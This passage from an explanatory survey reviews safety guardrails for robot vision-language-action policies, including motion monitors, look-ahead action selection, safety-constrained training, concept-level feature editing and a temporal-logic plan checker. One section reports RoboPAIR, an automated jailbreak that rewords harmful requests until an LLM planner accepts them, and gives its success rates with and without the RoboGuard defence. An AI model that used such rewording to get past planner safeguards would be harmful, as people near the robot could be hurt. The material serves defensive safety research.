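| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Speed violations somewhat predicted failure for VQ-BeT but had almost no predictive value for ACT. For Diffusion Policy, they were slightly associated with success, which Gupta attributes to successful runs having larger, more confident movements. Reversals predicted failure for all three, probably because a policy making no progress tends to move back and forth. Jerk predicted failure best for VQ-BeT, whose commands jump when it switches from one code to another.

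Enforcing the limits didn't raise success rates either. Success went from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these drops is statistically significant, though with only 50 runs per condition for ACT, a real drop of 6 points would be hard to detect. Gupta concludes that most of ACT's failures come from wrong actions that look physically valid.

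This is a small study by a single author. The AUROC figures come from 250 of the episodes, and ACT performed a different task from the other two policies, so its results may reflect the task as much as the architecture. Gupta tested three of the eleven types of VLA architecture he counts, and none of the three was a flow-matching policy or one like OpenVLA. He computed the reversal rate over whole episodes, so the results don't show how early a monitor could raise an alarm.

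Speed limits are still useful despite the finding, because they are meant to soften collisions rather than detect policy errors. A reversal monitor could detect some of these errors, but it would miss a robot that smoothly drops the wrong cup into the bin. Gupta points out that no monitor of actions alone can find such errors. Whether an action is right also depends on the scene and the instruction.

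### A permitted step into a dead end

A series of permitted steps can also get a robot into trouble. Suppose it has to carry a cup out of a living room where a rug is off limits. It has four options, and it would get stuck behind the sofa.

| Action | Policy's probability | Allowed now? | Chance of finishing safely afterwards | Probability after masking | Probability after looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
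| Cross the rug | 16/27 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go behind the sofa | 8/27 | Yes | 0 | 8/11 | 0 |
| Take the cluttered passage | 2/27 | Yes | 1/4 | 2/11 | 1/3 |
| Take the long way round | 1/27 | Yes | 1 | 1/11 | 2/3 |

A mask that checks only the next action, like SafeDec's, rules out the rug and makes the sofa the most likely choice. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, the source of these numbers, calls such a choice a safe dead end because the action passes the check but leaves the policy no chance of finishing the task safely.

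The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and then finishes safely with probability $Z(a)$, the share of $a$ among all the runs that finish safely is

$$q(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,Z(a)}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,Z(b)}$$

The full version in the paper also weights each future by its reward and safety cost. $Z$ depends on the policy, so a dead end for one policy may not be a dead end for another. A better policy might, for example, reverse out from behind the sofa.

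$Z$ is hard to find while the robot is moving. One way is to simulate many continuations of each action and count how many end well. The paper proves how many continuations are enough to identify the best action with a given probability. For the four actions above and a probability of 95%, its formula gives about 1,600 continuations per action. Fewer may work in practice, but even a few dozen would be slow to simulate.

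The practical version, VICS-G, therefore simulates nothing. It keeps the policy's choice unless an alarm goes off, for example because the policy is about to repeat a move that has just failed or caused a collision. If one does, VICS-G compares that choice with the policy's 12 most likely actions. Each action's score combines its probability, a penalty for recent harm and repetition, and a rough substitute for $Z$ that mainly penalizes actions the robot has recently tried.

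The tests used Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated household tasks in which violations such as collisions add to a safety cost. For each task, they compared a standard policy with one trained for safety. Each cell shows the average safety cost per run, followed by the success rate.

| Task and policy | Unmodified | Next-action check | VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, standard | 1.66 / 89.4% | 0.93 / 77.5% | 1.63 / 89.4% |
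| Pick up, safety-trained | 0.40 / 92.5% | 0.26 / 85.0% | 0.34 / 93.1% |
| Find an object, standard | 7.97 / 78.0% | 0.93 / 67.5% | 3.39 / 75.5% |
| Find an object, safety-trained | 1.12 / 85.0% | 0.26 / 81.5% | 0.86 / 85.0% |
| Fetch, standard | 15.05 / 48.8% | 2.97 / 30.8% | 10.78 / 51.2% |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 3.47 / 57.0% | 1.74 / 36.6% | 3.01 / 55.8% |

VICS-G lowered the cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%, and success stayed within 2.5 points of the unmodified policy. The next-action check lowered the cost further, but partly by ending runs early, which prevents further harm but also stops the robot from working. The early endings may be specific to this baseline, since its score omits most penalties for the action that ends the task. The check is based on an idea from SafeDec but doesn't predict where the robot will be, so the comparison provides little evidence about SafeDec itself.

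It is also doubtful that looking ahead produced the gains. When the researchers removed the substitute for $Z$ and kept everything else, in all six settings the changes in cost and violations were small enough to be due to chance. With the standard policy for finding objects, the substitute lowered success by 3 points. Most of the benefit may come from the alarm and the penalties for repeating failed moves.

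VICS-G can't guarantee that the robot avoids dead ends. If the alarm doesn't go off when the policy steers the robot behind the sofa, the software never evaluates the alternatives. The score doesn't estimate the chance of finishing safely. The alarm also uses collision and cost signals from the simulator.

An extended version simulated the future once per run, with four continuations for each of up to three actions. The share of runs that finished without any safety cost rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, but this increase could be due to chance.

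### The same movement with a knife

A robot can hand over a cup and a knife with the same trajectory, so a limit on speed, force or position that allows one handover also allows the other, even if a small child is reaching for the object.

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the ICML conference, distinguishes three kinds of safety. Action safety means staying within physical limits, such as avoiding collisions and excessive force. Decision safety means doing something appropriate in the situation, so a robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove, however gently. Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable and trustworthy over time. Masks, projections and barrier functions can enforce little beyond action safety.

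*HazardArena* measures the decision safety of policies by pairing each dangerous task, such as inserting an object into a power socket, with harmless ones that need the same skill, such as inserting it into a harmless slot. On a real arm, π0 trained only on harmless demonstrations completed 46.0% of the harmless tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When the task was to hand something to a baby (a soft mannequin in the experiment), the figures were 89% and 82%. In simulation, further training on harmless tasks raised success on the dangerous tasks as well as the harmless ones.

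In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached a nearly irreversible stage, such as holding the object at the socket, in 61%. The completion rate understates the danger, since some runs avoided harm only because the robot fumbled.

Adding demonstrations in which the robot backs away from dangerous instructions cut completion of such instructions on the real arm to 0.4%, with no loss on harmless tasks. Most of the remaining failures in simulation were in pairs where the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike. The policy may have learned which scenes call for backing away, but not why they do.

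A separate vision-language model that judged each task recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in the test but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet.

### Training the policy to avoid harm

The safety-trained policies in the Safety-CHORES table come from SafeVLA, and so does the benchmark. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a policy by reinforcement learning to solve

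$$\max_\theta\ J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) \le b$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward for the task, $J_c$ the expected safety cost and $b$ a limit on that cost. A multiplier on the cost rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't, so nobody has to choose a fixed penalty in advance.

The training scenes give the robot many chances to do harm: narrow corners, obstacles that have left its field of view, fragile objects standing close together, a knife balanced on an edge, and equipment it must not touch, such as a hot stove. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot in simple rooms without these hazards, its cost score for finding an object was 5.01 instead of 1.85.

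They compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning for task success alone. SafeVLA's safety cost was 83.58% lower across the three tasks. For fetching, it fell from 43.4 to 8.1. Success rose by 3.85% in relative terms, or about three percentage points. In tests where the task was practically impossible, FLaRe collided repeatedly and had an average cost of 71.7, compared with 2.2 for SafeVLA.

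Of the responses considered here, safety training covers the widest range of harm. It teaches the policy to avoid collisions, to stop pushing repeatedly against a blocked route and to keep away from a few dangerous objects. But it doesn't fully prevent any of these harms. The limit, $b$, applies to the *expected* cost, so a policy can satisfy it while some runs go badly. Zhang and colleagues also set $b$ at 20% of FLaRe's cost, which allows some violations. Unfamiliar colours raised the cost of finding an object from 1.85 to 3.10. On a physical robot, they showed videos of one pick-up task but gave no success or cost figures.

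The policy also learns to avoid only the harms that the cost measures. Fan and colleagues note that SafeVLA's cost exists only in its own simulated environment. If nobody adds a cost for handing a knife to a child, the training does not teach the policy to avoid it.

### Looking for dangerous concepts inside the model

A VLA has to represent the knife internally before it can act on it, so software might detect the danger in that representation. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds a dictionary of concepts such as "bowl", "gasoline" and "toxic". For each concept, a language model writes instructions that mention it. The software runs these instructions through the policy and records the internal features from the last layer before the action head. The main direction in which these features vary becomes the dictionary entry $u_i$. The language model also rates each concept's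 harmfulness from 0 to 1, which gives a weight $w_i$.

While the robot works, the software describes the current features $h$ as a combination of a few dictionary entries with coefficients $z_i$ and calculates

$$s(h) = \sum_{i \in \text{harmful}} w_i\,|z_i|$$

If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the software shrinks the coefficients of the eight riskiest concepts by 60% and passes the edited features to the action head. The rest of the features stay as they were, and the policy needs no retraining.

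In simulation, the method reduced how often OpenVLA carried out harmful instructions, such as putting a can of petrol on a lit stove, from 84.7% to 7.8%. For π0.5, the rate fell from 86.3% to 9.1%. Success on normal tasks fell by less than 3 percentage points. OpenVLA outputs tokens and π0.5 uses a flow-matching head, so the method doesn't depend on the action representation.

Wen and colleagues' method addresses only harmful meaning, and only hazards that someone anticipated. It reduced harmful success from 73.4% to 27.6% with a dictionary built from a different dataset, and to 10.9% with one built from the right dataset. They also state that the method doesn't handle perception failures, unstable control or unexpected contact.

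The formula adds up concepts one at a time, so "put the petrol on the stove" and "take the petrol off the stove" could get similar scores, although the second makes the kitchen safer. There is also no guarantee that the edited features lead to a safe movement, so the command still needs its own limits.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

Some robots have a language model that writes a plan as a list of function calls, such as "go to the doorway" and "inspect the drill". Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built RoboGuard to check such plans. An engineer gives it general rules in advance, such as not harming anyone. A second language model, which never receives the user's request, combines these rules with the robot's current map and writes formulas in temporal logic, for example

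$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{goto(person)} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\big(\text{goto(doorway)} \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\neg\text{goto(doorway)}\big)$$

The formulas require that the robot never drive to the person and that it leave the doorway if it enters. Conventional software checks the plan against them, and a plan that fails doesn't reach the robot.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against RoboPAIR, an automated attack that rewords a harmful request until the planner accepts it. RoboGuard reduced the share of attacks that produced a harmful plan from 92.3% to 2.3% and allowed every safe task. An attacker with full access to RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a real wheeled robot, the attack worked every time without RoboGuard and never with it. That test used only 35 harmful requests, so the true failure rate could be as high as 8%.

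The second model never receives the user's words, so a misleading request can change the task but not the safety rules. The formulas it writes can still be wrong. In a separate test, the attack success rate rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the second model had to write them without reasoning step by step.

RoboGuard checks whether a plan's meaning is harmful, and it can catch dead ends that an engineer's rules describe, such as a blocked exit, but it depends on an accurate map. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore because the map contained no people, then intervened once the robot detected someone. If the robot's perception had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no rule to apply.

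RoboGuard has nothing to check in most VLAs, because they turn images directly into commands. Ravichandran and colleagues say VLAs need their own guardrails. A checker could read the subtask in π0.7's prompt. It would approve "pick up the peeler", but the policy could still pick up the knife beside it.

### Turning meaning into a limit

Kim and colleagues argue that no single safeguard can cover all three kinds of safety. A model that recognises a dangerous handover is too slow to prevent a collision, and a fast collision filter can't recognise the handover. They propose two gates outside the policy. A decision gate approves or rejects plans, and an action gate corrects commands just before they reach the motors.

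Their main example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. If the decision gate applied a rule against hot objects near children, the robot would freeze with the pan in its hand. The monitoring software could instead enlarge the keep-out zone around the child, say to 1 metre for a hot pan from 0.3 metres for an ordinary object. The action gate can enforce that distance, so the robot slows down, goes around the child and puts the pan somewhere else. The decision gate would step in only if the action gate found no safe way to continue.

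This division of labour suits the tools in the earlier sections, since a barrier function can enforce a distance of 1 metre as easily as 0.3. But the paper argues for an architecture and reports no experiments. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor built on a large model may share training data with the policy and make the same mistakes. They also expect the decision gate to be slow at times, so the action gate would have to be cautious until the decision arrives.

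Human-centred safety is the hardest kind to turn into a limit. Kim and colleagues describe methods that infer what people want or learn their preferences, but these can't prevent an unsafe action when those estimates are wrong. People's expectations of a robot also change as they get used to it, so a distance that feels safe in the first week may not be the right one a month later.
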